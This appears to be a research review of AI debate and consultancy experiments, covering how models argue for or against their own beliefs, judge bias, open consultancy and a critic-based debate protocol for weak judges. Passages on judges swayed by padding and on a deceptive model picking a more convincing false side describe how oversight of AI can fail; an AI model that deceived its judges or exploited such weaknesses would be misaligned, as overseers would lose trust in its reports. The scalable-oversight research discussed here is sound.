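Carro and colleagues wanted a measure of quality that did not depend on the debate judge's verdict, so they had GPT-5-chat, an OpenAI model, compare arguments in pairs. For each question and debater, they randomly drew three arguments for the debater's measured position and three against it. On the scientist question, a pair might contain one of o3's arguments for stopping work and one of o3's arguments for carrying on. The comparison prompt included the question and the two arguments, but not who had written them or the writer's measured position.

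Both arguments in each pair came from the same model, so a general difference in skill between o3 and Gemini can't affect the result. GPT-5-chat compared the two arguments on four criteria.

| Criterion | Definition | Which argument GPT-5-chat picked |
|---|---|---|
| Global relevance | How much the argument contributes to understanding the topic | More often the belief-contrary one (p < 0.0001) |
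| Clarity | Whether it keeps to the issue and uses correct, unambiguous language | More often the belief-contrary one (p < 0.0001) |
| Evidence support | Whether it backs its claims with relevant facts, data, statistics or concrete examples | More often the belief-contrary one (p < 0.0001) |
| Defensive or attacking strategy | Whether it protects its own position from criticism or challenges the other side's premises, conclusion or relevance | The belief-contrary one as *less* attacking in 46.38% of pairs (p = 0.0027) |

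The first three criteria come from earlier research on argument quality. GPT-5-chat preferred the belief-contrary arguments on relevance and clarity for all four models. The overall preference appeared in simultaneous debates, sequential debates and consultancies.

Carro and colleagues added the fourth criterion themselves because they expected a model defending its own view to have more arguments for that view and less need to attack the other one. They prompted GPT-5-chat to choose the less attacking of the two arguments and gave phrases such as "my opponent" as a sign of attack. It chose the belief-contrary argument 46.38% of the time and the belief-consistent one the other 53.62%, so the models attacked slightly more when they argued against their own positions, as the researchers had expected. This criterion describes strategy and doesn't show that either argument is better. Its meaning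 is unclear in consultancy, where a consultant has no opponent to attack.

Each protocol has 1,740 comparisons per criterion, from three pairs for each of four models on 145 questions. If GPT-5-chat picked the belief-contrary argument in 807 of them, the share is 46.38%, and a standard test of whether that differs from half gives p = 0.0027. Both figures match the reported ones, so the result must come from a single protocol, probably sequential debate, because the paper presents it beside the results for that protocol.

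With this many comparisons, even a split of about 55% to 45% would give p < 0.0001, so the p-values for relevance, clarity and evidence show that GPT-5-chat had a preference, but not that it was large.

The test also treats all 1,740 comparisons as independent, although they come in groups of three from the same model arguing about the same question. In the extreme case where all three always came out the same way, there would be only 580 independent comparisons, and the p-value for the attacking criterion would rise from 0.0027 to about 0.09. The small difference in attacking strategy may therefore be due to chance. The other three results are further from the significance threshold, and they are more convincing because they recur across the protocols.

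### What the ratings did not measure

GPT-5-chat had to choose one argument from each pair and gave no scores. Its choice between o3's two arguments about the scientist would be recorded the same way whether both were excellent and one was very slightly clearer, or one was excellent and the other incoherent. The ratings therefore show which side's arguments it tended to choose, but not how good either side's arguments were.

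GPT-5-chat also read each argument without the rest of its debate. An argument from the third round may consist mostly of replies to points that GPT-5-chat never saw. The debate judge read those points and could assess whether the replies answered them. The two measures therefore differ, because a clear and well-supported paragraph can still fail to answer the objection it was meant to address.

Carro and colleagues write that models cite more evidence and give more examples when they argue against their beliefs, but this finding rests on GPT-5-chat's judgment of which argument was better supported. The evidence criterion covers the amount of evidence as well as its relevance and credibility. Nobody counted the examples or checked whether the facts and statistics were true, so an invented figure could have helped an argument as much as a real one.

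The researchers also did not count words or measure complexity, which would have helped test their explanation of the result. They cite research finding that lying takes people mental effort and often leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories, and suggest that readers may mistake this elaboration for quality. They add that it is unclear whether this applies to AI systems. The belief-contrary arguments may have been more elaborate, but none of the four criteria measures that. A difference in length is even less likely, because both sides had the same limit of about 200 words per turn. One side could still have used more of its limit, and counting the words in the existing transcripts would settle the question.

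The largest omission is that Carro and colleagues did not test whether the arguments GPT-5-chat preferred came from debates the debating model had won or lost. Different evaluators decided the winner and rated argument quality. They answered different questions, and one read the whole debate while the other read one argument. Belief-consistent arguments did better on one measure and belief-contrary arguments on the other, but this doesn't show that making an argument clearer or better supported loses a model votes. Within each side, the better-rated arguments may well have won more often.

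Carro and colleagues list several limitations besides their weak measure of beliefs. Because the questions have no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether the judge was accurate. The gap in ability between the debaters and the judge was also smaller than the gap debate is meant to handle. They also ask how far GPT-5-chat's own beliefs influenced its choices, even though they instructed it to consider only the stated criteria.

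They nevertheless suggest that human judges might give better training signals if they knew that models are more persuasive when arguing for what they believe. It is hard to see how a judge could apply this without knowing which side the model believes, and GPT-4o, at least, rarely detected when Kabir and colleagues' models were writing in a role.

No people judged the debates or rated the arguments, which Carro and colleagues name as their first limitation. Their later experiment had 507 human judges, but they used factual claims and assigned one debater the true statement and the other the false one. They sorted the arguments by truth and did not measure what the debaters believed, so it is still unknown whether people share either model's preferences.

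## Possible explanations for the split between winning and rated quality

Carro and colleagues call their two main results paradoxical. The models won more often when they defended their measured positions, yet GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments they wrote for the other side. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief takes more effort and so produces fuller arguments. Several other explanations also fit the results, and some don't involve belief.

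### Extra effort

The effort explanation, an analogy with human liars, could explain only the quality ratings. Even if GPT-5-chat rated arguments higher merely because they were fuller, that would not explain why those arguments lose. The explanation needs a further assumption, for example that sincere arguments have some other property that persuades the judge.

The evidence that liars say more is mixed. Carro and colleagues take the claim from Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg (2018), who studied truthful and deceptive answers in interviews. An interviewee who lies has to make up events and details, which a model defending "yes" on a moral question does not. Carro and colleagues also cite a study on the mental effort of lying. Its task was much closer to debate, and its results on length go against the analogy. In that study, *Truth or lie* (2023), Sarzynska-Wawer, Pawlak and colleagues asked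 400 Polish speakers for their views on divisive topics such as compulsory vaccination and legal abortion, then picked two topics on which each person held an extreme view. Each person argued for their real view and for the opposite one, aloud on one topic and in writing on the other. The researchers told participants that other people would try to guess their true opinion, so everyone had a reason to be convincing both times.

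People used an estimated 17% fewer words when they argued against their own views. Their vocabulary was also simpler, although their sentences were just as complex. Sarzynska-Wawer and colleagues think people had more facts and arguments ready for opinions they already held. They also describe a review by Hauch and colleagues of 44 studies, in which liars told shorter and less elaborate stories. In most of this research, the extra effort of lying leaves people with less to say.

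One exception, an earlier experiment that Sarzynska-Wawer and colleagues discuss, fits the analogy better. People had to convince a partner of an opinion that the partner couldn't verify, and their written lies were longer than their true statements. They may have added reasons because they had no checkable facts to offer. A debate about a moral dilemma is similar in that respect, so the analogy could hold for arguments about values even if it fails for arguments about facts.

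It is also unclear what effort would mean for a language model. A person arguing against their own belief has to hold back what they think while composing something else. A model that writes its answer directly does roughly the same amount of computation for each word, whichever side it defends. GPT-4o works this way, so extra thinking time can't explain why GPT-5-chat preferred GPT-4o's belief-contrary arguments on clarity and relevance. Thinking time could matter for o3, which reasons at length before it answers and might reason for longer on one side than on the other. Carro and colleagues note that practice makes lying easier for people, and models have had a lot of practice writing whatever case a user asks for.

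The analogy would mostly fail if the arguments o3 wrote against its own beliefs were neither longer nor more detailed than its other arguments, and if o3 did no more reasoning before writing them.

### How people argue for assigned sides

The analogy with lying also assumes that the speaker's belief stays the same, but human debaters' beliefs change. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2019), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 100 two-person teams at student debating tournaments in Munich and Rotterdam. The organisers announced each motion 15 minutes before the debate and randomly assigned teams to support or oppose it. Just before the debate, the researchers asked debaters how likely a related fact was to be true. For example, if the motion was to break up technology companies that own both a platform and products sold on it, debaters might estimate how likely it was that over 60% of Americans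 wanted more regulation of major technology companies. Accurate estimates improved their chance of a cash prize, which gave them a reason to report their real beliefs.

After 15 minutes of preparation, the debaters' factual beliefs had moved toward their assigned side, leaving a gap of 21.5% of a standard deviation between supporters and opponents. Supporters gave a 53% chance that their side would win at least half of the debates in the other rooms, compared with 49% among opponents, although this happened only 43% of the time. Hearing the other side's arguments did not bring the two groups' beliefs back together. The debaters had mostly thought of arguments for their own side, and Schwardmann and colleagues found that this imbalance could explain about half of the effect.

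If language models shift in a similar way, an argument that starts out belief-contrary becomes less so as the debate goes on. The advantage of defending a measured position should then shrink from the first round to the third. Carro and colleagues drew one argument from each round for the quality comparisons, which would allow a similar check on the ratings. If the preference for belief-contrary arguments were just as strong in the third round as in the first, that would suggest either that the models had not persuaded themselves or that their beliefs had little to do with the ratings.

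Research on devil's advocates, people who argue against a group's view because someone has asked them to, is closer to the result on winning. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that sincere dissenters stimulated better thinking in groups than devil's advocates did. But people in a group usually know when someone is playing devil's advocate and may discount the argument because of it, whereas Carro and colleagues' judge had no information about what the debaters believed. The group experiment also measured the listeners' ideas, and a speaker can prompt good ideas without making a good case.

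### Unpopular answers need more support

One of Carro and colleagues' questions is whether you would make your friends laugh by joking about the height of someone struggling to reach the top shelf in a grocery store. A debater arguing for "no" can rely on a norm that nearly every reader shares, while one arguing for "yes" has to explain why the joke might be harmless, perhaps by describing how friends tease each other, and answer the obvious objection. The case for "yes" may contain more evidence and more points that the reader had not considered, and still fail to convince anyone.

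This explanation does not depend on who is arguing. The models' measured position is usually the popular answer, so arguments for it win. Arguments for the other answer need more support, so they get higher ratings for evidence. They also have more room to score well on relevance, which GPT-5-chat's instructions defined as contributing to "a high-quality understanding of the overall topic." The explanation also fits the slight tendency of belief-contrary arguments to attack more, since they have to overcome the accepted answer. It accounts less well for clarity, because a strained defence of an odd answer should be harder to state clearly.

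Sarzynska-Wawer and colleagues' experiment gives this explanation some indirect support. Their topics divided the participants, so many questions had sincere and insincere speakers on both sides, and arguing against a belief did not lead to fuller statements. If the models' arguments against their beliefs really did contain more evidence, the side they were defending is at least as likely a cause as their disbelief. Even that study did not fully separate position from sincerity. True statements contained more negative words than false ones, and the researchers suggest that most participants may have disliked what they were asked about, in which case the negative words came from the position and not from sincerity.

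If this explanation is right, the difference in ratings should be large on one-sided questions, such as the one about the joke in the grocery store, and small on balanced ones, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. A difference of the same size on both would be evidence against it. Carro and colleagues could check this by splitting their existing comparisons into these two groups.

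### A judge that prefers one answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which judged the debates, may have preferred the popular answer regardless of how well anyone argued. Its verdicts on a typical question nearly all went the same way. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that models rate arguments for their own views higher even when told to judge only the rhetoric. A judge can also take a firm side on a question it would give a balanced answer to if asked directly. When *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested five models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions without a consensus answer, the models' ability to give nuanced answers did not carry over to judging or debating.

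This matters most when all the debaters hold the same belief. If all four models answer "no" to a question, every argument for "no" matches the debater's belief and every argument for "yes" contradicts it. A judge biased toward "no" then produces the same pattern of wins as a real advantage from arguing for what one believes.

Carro and colleagues do not report in their appendices how many questions the models disagreed on, but several details suggest that the number was small. They grouped the moral questions by the norm that the models put first, apparently with one norm per question for all four models, which would be difficult if the models had often taken opposite sides. For most of the opinion questions, they could identify only one kind of answer, which gave priority to science and technology. Their formula for the separate belief-consistent and belief-contrary ratings also covers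 only debates in which one model defends its own position and the other argues against its own. When two models disagree, either both defend their own positions or, after they swap sides, neither does, so the formula does not cover their debates. The models' recorded answers would give an exact count.

A simple model shows what the disagreements are needed for. Let *k* be the first debater's lead over the second in general skill, measured in Elo points. Let *s* be the number of points that a debater gains from arguing for "no", either because the judge prefers that answer or because it is easier to defend. Let *b* be the number of points a debater gains from arguing for its own position. The first debater's total lead depends on what the two models believe:

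| Measured positions | First debater argues "no" | First debater argues "yes" | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models hold "no" | *k* + *s* + *b* | *k* − *s* − *b* | *s* + *b* |
| First holds "no", second holds "yes" | *k* + *s* | *k* − *s* | *s* |

When the models agree, the debates show only the sum of *s* and *b*. If the sum is 100 points and the debaters are equally skilled, the one arguing for its own belief wins 64% of the time, however the 100 points are divided between belief and side. When the models disagree, both debaters gain *b* in one debate and neither does in the other, so *b* cancels out and leaves *s*.

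The useful questions are therefore those that divide the models, such as one on which three models hold "no" and one holds "yes". Three of the six pairs then agree and three disagree, so subtracting the result for one kind of pair from the result for the other gives *b*. If half the difference is 100 points in both kinds of pair, belief contributes nothing. If it is 100 points in the pairs that agree and zero in the pairs that disagree, belief accounts for all of it.

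The judge's preference could be large enough to affect the belief-consistent win rate. If the models always agreed, that rate would be the share of verdicts for their shared position. In simultaneous debates, the judge gave 84.5% of its verdicts to its usual answer. Suppose that answer matched the models' position on four questions out of five, and the judge was equally consistent on every question. Belief-consistent arguments would then win about 71% of the time (0.8 × 84.5% + 0.2 × 15.5%), even if the models' beliefs contributed nothing.

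One published result counts against the simplest version of this explanation. If the models always agreed and only the judge's fixed preference *s* mattered, every model would gain the same number of points from arguing for the popular answer, so all four would have the same gap between their two ratings. But in sequential debates the gap was much larger for GPT-4o than for o3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of that difference could be noise, and GPT-4o may just be bad at defending unpopular answers, which would not require any belief.

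The judge's preference for its own views can't easily explain the quality ratings either. GPT-5-chat has probably learned many of the same moral positions as the debaters, so this preference should have led it to rate belief-consistent arguments higher, but it rated the others higher. The explanation therefore needs a second factor, and an obvious candidate is the extra support that unpopular answers need. Together, the two factors would produce more wins for the measured position and higher ratings for the opposite one, even if the debaters' beliefs had no effect.

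To test whether the judge's own preferences affected the results, researchers could ask Claude 3.5 Haiku each question before it reads any arguments. If its answers matched the models' positions only about half the time, its preferences would not explain why belief-consistent arguments won. Researchers could also repeat the debates with a judge that prefers the opposite answer on some of the questions. If the advantage on those questions switched to the side the new judge prefers, it would not come from the debaters' beliefs.

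### Writing for the wrong audience

The debaters may also have been writing for a fictional judge, if the researchers filled in the slot for a hostile persona during the debates. That slot appears in the first-round instructions for both debaters and for consultants, but not in the instructions for later rounds. The second debater's first-round instructions include the transcript so far, which fits sequential debates, and the appendices contain no separate instructions for simultaneous debates. The version without a persona covers only the choice of side. It is therefore unclear which of the scored debates, if any, used the persona.

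The evidence is better for consultancy. Carro and colleagues report results for consultants who chose a side against their measured position. Models rarely did this unless they saw a hostile persona, so without one there would have been almost no such consultants to report on.

Belief-contrary arguments could lose because the judge described in the model's instructions differs from the real one. For example, a model that ranks duty above retribution might be told that its judge is vindictive. When it argues for retribution, the described judge seems sympathetic, so the model may appeal to the satisfaction of revenge. This appeal fails because the real judge does not have that character. When the model argues for duty, the described judge seems unsympathetic, so the model may choose reasons that would persuade almost anyone, including the real judge.

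Its effect on the ratings is harder to predict. A model that expects a sympathetic reader may argue more directly, which could make the argument clearer, but it may also leave out evidence that seems unnecessary for that reader. GPT-5-chat rated belief-contrary arguments higher on both clarity and evidence, so this explanation fits the ratings less well than the wins.

Running the same debates with the persona slot left empty would settle whether the persona causes the advantage of belief-consistent arguments. If the advantage stayed the same size, the persona would not be the cause. Carro and colleagues used suitable instructions in their 2026 study with human judges, telling debaters only that a judge would decide the winner after three rounds. That study can't answer the question because it sorted arguments by truth instead of belief.

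### Winning and quality as separate properties

The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because an argument can be clear, relevant and well supported without changing anyone's mind. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B debated 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates. Five people read each anonymised debate, picked a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions of quality.

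In the study by Belluzzo and colleagues, the model generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most matters of substance, including evidence, originality and convincingness. It won 256 of 500 verdicts (51.2%), which is indistinguishable from an even record, so its advantage in clarity gained it few extra wins, if any. The comparison is useful because the same people gave both the verdicts and the scores, whereas Carro and colleagues used a different model for each. But the two studies match only on clarity, since Belluzzo and colleagues found no advantage in evidence. Even for clarity, they found only that it did little or nothing to help the model win, which is a weaker result than finding that clarity is associated with losing.

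Language models can be persuaded by things that have even less to do with the quality of an argument. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model answered a question and then read a message from another model arguing for a different answer. The researchers counted how often the first model switched to that answer. Some of the persuaders were reasoning models, and the researchers varied what accompanied their messages.

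| Added to the persuasive message | Share of models that switched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Padding worked nearly as well as real reasoning, and repetition worked better. Content still mattered, since the wrong reasoning made the message less persuasive than no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues examined a small model's internal activity and found that it gave far more weight to each word of the conclusion than to each word of the explanation. When they hid the key words of the conclusion, a model that had switched no longer did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because hiding the conclusion can also hide which answer the message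 supports.

These results weaken the effort explanation, in which belief-contrary arguments are longer but lose more often. If those arguments were longer, a judge that prefers length should have picked them more often, but Carro and colleagues' judge picked them less often. Repetition is a more plausible cause. A model that defends its own position may state its conclusion more often or more firmly, which could win verdicts without making the argument more relevant or better supported. Nobody has checked whether the models did this. Zhao and colleagues studied models that changed their own answer after one message, and a judge that reads two opposing cases may react differently.

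Researchers could run two tests on the existing transcripts. The first would check whether the better-rated arguments for each side won more often. If they did, something other than quality would have to explain why the better-rated side lost. The second would swap the evaluators, so that GPT-5-chat judged the full debates and Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the individual arguments. If GPT-5-chat also gave the belief-contrary side more wins, the split would come from a disagreement between the two evaluators, not from a difference between winning and quality.

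### A design that would separate the explanations

The problems with the existing experiments suggest another, which none of these researchers has run. It would give debaters opposite beliefs about an invented subject, so that neither answer is more popular and the judge does not already favor one.

The subject could be whether the glassmakers of a fictional town used river sand or quarry sand. Researchers would write a set of documents with equally strong evidence for each answer, then train two copies of one model on them. Only the final document would differ, settling the question in favour of river sand for one copy and quarry sand for the other. Both copies would be trained on the same arguments, so neither could argue its own side better merely because it had learned more about that side. The researchers would ask each copy the question directly, in several wordings, to check that it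 had adopted the intended belief. They would also ask the judge, a copy of the model without this training, to confirm that it had no preference.

Each copy would then argue for both answers against the same opponent, another untrained copy with access to the same evidence. Suppose the win rates were these:

| | Argues for river sand | Argues for quarry sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy that believes river sand** | 72% | 52% |
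| **Copy that believes quarry sand** | 60% | 56% |

The belief-consistent arguments won 72% and 56% of the time, an average of 64%. The belief-contrary ones won 52% and 60%, an average of 56%. Arguing for the believed side therefore raised the win rate by 8 points. Arguments for river sand averaged 66% and those for quarry sand 54%, so arguing for river sand raised it by 12 points. If researchers had tested only the first copy, they would have found a 20-point advantage for belief-consistent arguments and attributed all of it to belief. If they had tested only the second, they would have found a 4-point disadvantage.

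The same calculation works for quality ratings, and a few additions would test the remaining explanations. Counting the words in each argument and in the reasoning before it would test the effort explanation. To measure the effect of the supposed audience, researchers could tell some debaters that the judge favours river sand, tell others that it favours quarry sand and tell the rest nothing. Having two evaluators each pick winners and rate arguments would show whether the split depends on the evaluator or on the question it answers.

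A belief about glassmaking is easy to teach because nothing in the model's earlier training conflicts with it. The model's refusal to take bribes comes from much more training, and may affect how it argues in ways that a newly learned fact doesn't. Even if the experiment found no effect of belief, researchers would still need to test moral questions on which models actually disagree.

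## Assigned and chosen sides on questions with a known answer

The moral questions in Carro and colleagues' experiment have no known answers, so nobody can say whether the judge was right to prefer belief-consistent arguments. On questions with a known answer, researchers can count how often each side leads the judge to the correct one.

The first debate experiments on questions with a known answer assigned debaters their sides. As Kenton and colleagues report in their 2024 paper, two studies from 2022 had people debate reading-comprehension questions and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. They also introduced consultancy as a baseline protocol for debate. Khan and colleagues then found clear gains with language models as debaters.

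### Why the correct side wins more often

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models. Some submitted their first draft, while others picked the most persuasive of several drafts or revised one after reading a critique of it. The debaters competed in a tournament on questions about stories that the judge could not read. Each debater received one Elo rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones. When two copies of the same debater meet, the gap between these ratings predicts how often the judge picks the correct answer. A gap of 200 points predicts 76% accuracy, which GPT-4-Turbo reached when it judged one of the strongest debaters. Without arguments, language-model judges were right 48% of the time.

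The debaters were more persuasive when they defended correct answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and found that judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive. The Elo formula links these two results, so the second mainly confirms the first on new questions. The pattern also held with two other models as judges.

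Consultancy went the other way. If c is the share of correct consultants that the judge believes, and i is the share of incorrect ones, then

accuracy = 1/2 + (c − i)/2

Language-model judges averaged 54% accuracy, so they picked the consultant's answer only 8 percentage points more often when it was correct than when it was incorrect. Selecting more persuasive arguments helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones and made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending incorrect ones.

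These results compare arguments for correct and incorrect answers, but on these questions the correct answer was usually also the one the model believed. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of them correctly when it could read the story, so as a debater it would have rejected most of the incorrect answers it had to defend. Reluctance to defend them may explain part of the gap. The models conceded so readily that a small change to the consultant's instructions affected another 3% of questions. Khan and colleagues chose the most plausible wrong answer to each question partly to reduce such concessions. On other datasets, debaters sometimes admitted errors they had introduced to support the wrong answer.

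Reluctance can't fully explain the gap between the two sides. If it did, picking the most persuasive of many drafts should narrow the gap by discarding the half-hearted ones. The gap did narrow in consultancy, but it widened in debate. A more likely cause is that the story contains better evidence for the correct answer. Judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote from the text, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. But correct debaters didn't always use the evidence well. When human judges picked the wrong answer after a debate, the correct debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of cases.

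Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested whether the result held beyond stories hidden from the judge. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, code, logic and images, and in most of them the judge could see everything the debaters saw. When sides were assigned, debate still beat consultancy. But it clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only when the debaters had an article the judge could not read, and even then the weakest judge did not benefit.

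Every debater was again more persuasive on the correct side, but Kenton and colleagues found that this advantage grew with the debater's rating only on the questions with a hidden article. Choosing the best of four drafts raised a debater's rating without making the judge noticeably more accurate. Khan and colleagues' most hopeful result, that rewarding persuasion also favours the truth, may therefore depend on quotations that the judge can trust.

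The judge must also be able to use a correct objection. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic problems in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case.

### Why random assignment handicaps consultancy

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that random assignment makes consultancy look worse than it would be in use, because a developer who asks a model for advice would not normally make it defend a randomly chosen answer. He proposed open consultancy, in which the model picks an answer and then justifies it. Training rewards the model for convincing the judge, and after training the developer uses the answer the model picks.

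A judge's accuracy can depend on whether a consultant is assigned a side or chooses one. Suppose a judge believes 95% of correct consultants and 39% of incorrect ones. If half the consultants are assigned the correct answer, the judge is right 78% of the time, as Khan and colleagues' human judges were. If the consultant could choose, and chose the correct answer 92.5% of the time as GPT-4-Turbo did, the judge would be right 92% of the time (0.925 × 95% + 0.075 × 61%), compared with the 88% those human judges achieved with debate. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model tends to make mistakes on questions where the wrong answer is easy to believe.

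But a judge who accepted every answer without reading it would be right 92.5% of the time, a problem random assignment is meant to avoid. A researcher who had used the even split in earlier experiments made this point in reply to Roger, and argued that open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also picks its answer.

The random assignment baseline tests whether a protocol helps a judge tell good cases from bad ones, and Roger accepted it for that purpose. The open consultancy baseline tests whether debate is worth using instead of a simpler method.

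He also made the bolder claim that open consultancy can work even if the model is trying to deceive the judge. If the best case for the correct answer is more convincing than the best case for the incorrect one, a model trained to convince has to pick the correct answer. Open consultancy may also outperform debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose arguments for the correct answer score 55 on average and arguments for the incorrect one score 50, but individual scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 20. A judge who compares one argument from each side will pick the correct answer only 57% of the time. A model that has learned these averages will pick it every time, because it scores higher on average.

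Akbir Khan, first author on the persuasion experiment, disputed the premise, arguing that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. Someone could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept either. In a debate, the judge has to compare them. If the false proof is more convincing, a deceptive model that can choose its side will always defend it, whereas random assignment would make it defend the true one half the time.

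The 8-point difference in Khan and colleagues' consultancies supports this objection. With such a small average advantage, the incorrect case was probably more convincing on many questions. Roger thinks the same experiment is more encouraging if the results are expressed as odds. Suppose that better arguments raise c from 90% to 98% and i from 60% to 85%. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 13, and judge accuracy falls from 65% to about 57%. But the odds of convincing the judge go from 6 times higher for the correct side to nearly 9 times higher, so a model choosing a side to win would still do better by arguing for the correct answer.

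Later studies have adopted Roger's version for some purposes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people who heard from an open consultant, either alone or with an added safeguard. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people deciding whether to accept a single model's answer are in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. It also limits the claim that debate beats consultancy to experiments in which the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time.

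### When a model defends its own answer

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate in 2024 without having any model choose a side. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then selected the existing transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the direct one. In a debate, they called the debater with that answer the protagonist. They therefore measured the effect of an assigned side that happened to match the model's own answer.

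The experiment is more relevant to belief than its name suggests. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. On the rest, the protagonist sincerely defended a wrong answer, while another copy of the model defended the correct answer, which it would have rejected.

In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced by the consultant's right and wrong answers. In open debate, the judge was somewhat less likely to accept a correct choice but much less likely to accept a wrong one. An insincere opponent still exposed many of the model's sincere mistakes.

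The effect on training could be large even if overall accuracy were the same. The acceptance rates in this example are invented, and the model's own answer is correct 84% of the time:

| | Judge accepts the model's correct answers | Judge accepts its wrong answers | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open consultancy** | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| **Open debate** | 80% | 40% | 77% |

If the reward is 1 when the judge accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, the consultant's average reward is 0.9 whether its answer is right or wrong, so this reward does not train it to correct its mistakes. The debater's average reward is twice as high for a correct answer as for a wrong one.

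A reader's question about the first published results led Kenton and colleagues to discover that they had mistakenly used the judge's direct answers, instead of the consultant's, to decide which transcripts counted as open. In their revised results, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than first reported. When the article was hidden, judges were also more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate.

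Another comparison in the 2024 paper bears on whether models argue better for what they believe. Consultants misled the judge more often when they had chosen the wrong answer themselves than when Kenton and colleagues had assigned them one regardless of what they thought. The researchers suggest that this is because the questions a model gets wrong are harder. But the model would have rejected most of the wrong answers it was assigned, so sincerity could also explain the difference. Consultants who chose correct answers and those who were assigned them did about equally well, but this is weak evidence about the effect of sincerity, because the model already agreed with most of the correct answers it was assigned.

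As with the moral questions, separating the two explanations would require models that disagree. Here, both would defend the same wrong answer.

### A critic that may agree

Kenton and colleagues' open debate required the opponent to disagree, but they proposed trying a version in which both debaters could defend the same answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested such a version. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic, the same model in another role, decided whether it agreed. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

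The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must find the rule that transforms one grid of coloured squares into another. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judge with macro-F1, which counts its performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. For each of the two classes,

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

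where TP is the number of solutions the judge rightly put in the class, FP the number it wrongly put there and FN the number it missed. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 60 solutions are right and 40 are wrong. A judge who approves them all has an accuracy of 60%, but its F1 is 0.75 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. A judge who approves 50 of the right ones and rejects 25 of the wrong ones has F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.67, for a macro-F1 of 0.73.

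| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points (not significant) |
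| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points (not significant) |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. The gains for the three successful pairings range from about 7 to 16 points. Adding a second independent consultant on the programming problems did not produce a similar improvement, so the extra computation is unlikely to be the cause of the gains.

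In an online discussion of the paper, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favor debate. If half the solutions are right, a judge who approves half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so it could score lower for this reason alone. The authors' reply answers the objection. They calculated that, for the larger Qwen pairing, random judges with the observed approval rates would score only about one point apart. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right and on wrong solutions, which rose by 13 to 14 points on the three successful pairings and barely changed on the other two.

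Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues report that the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points on the three pairings, while judges rejected about as many right solutions as before. These figures make sense only as shares of all verdicts, because if accuracy on right solutions stays the same, a 14-point rise in balanced accuracy means that the share of wrong solutions approved falls by about 28 points. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, since approving a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

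### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain. The critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The pairings that failed met neither condition. Their critics were no better than their judges at spotting wrong solutions, and the judges checked less when a critic was present. The smaller gpt-oss model had checked the solution itself in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy and 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67% to 53%. The three judges that improved checked the solution themselves in at least 88% of correct verdicts under both protocols.

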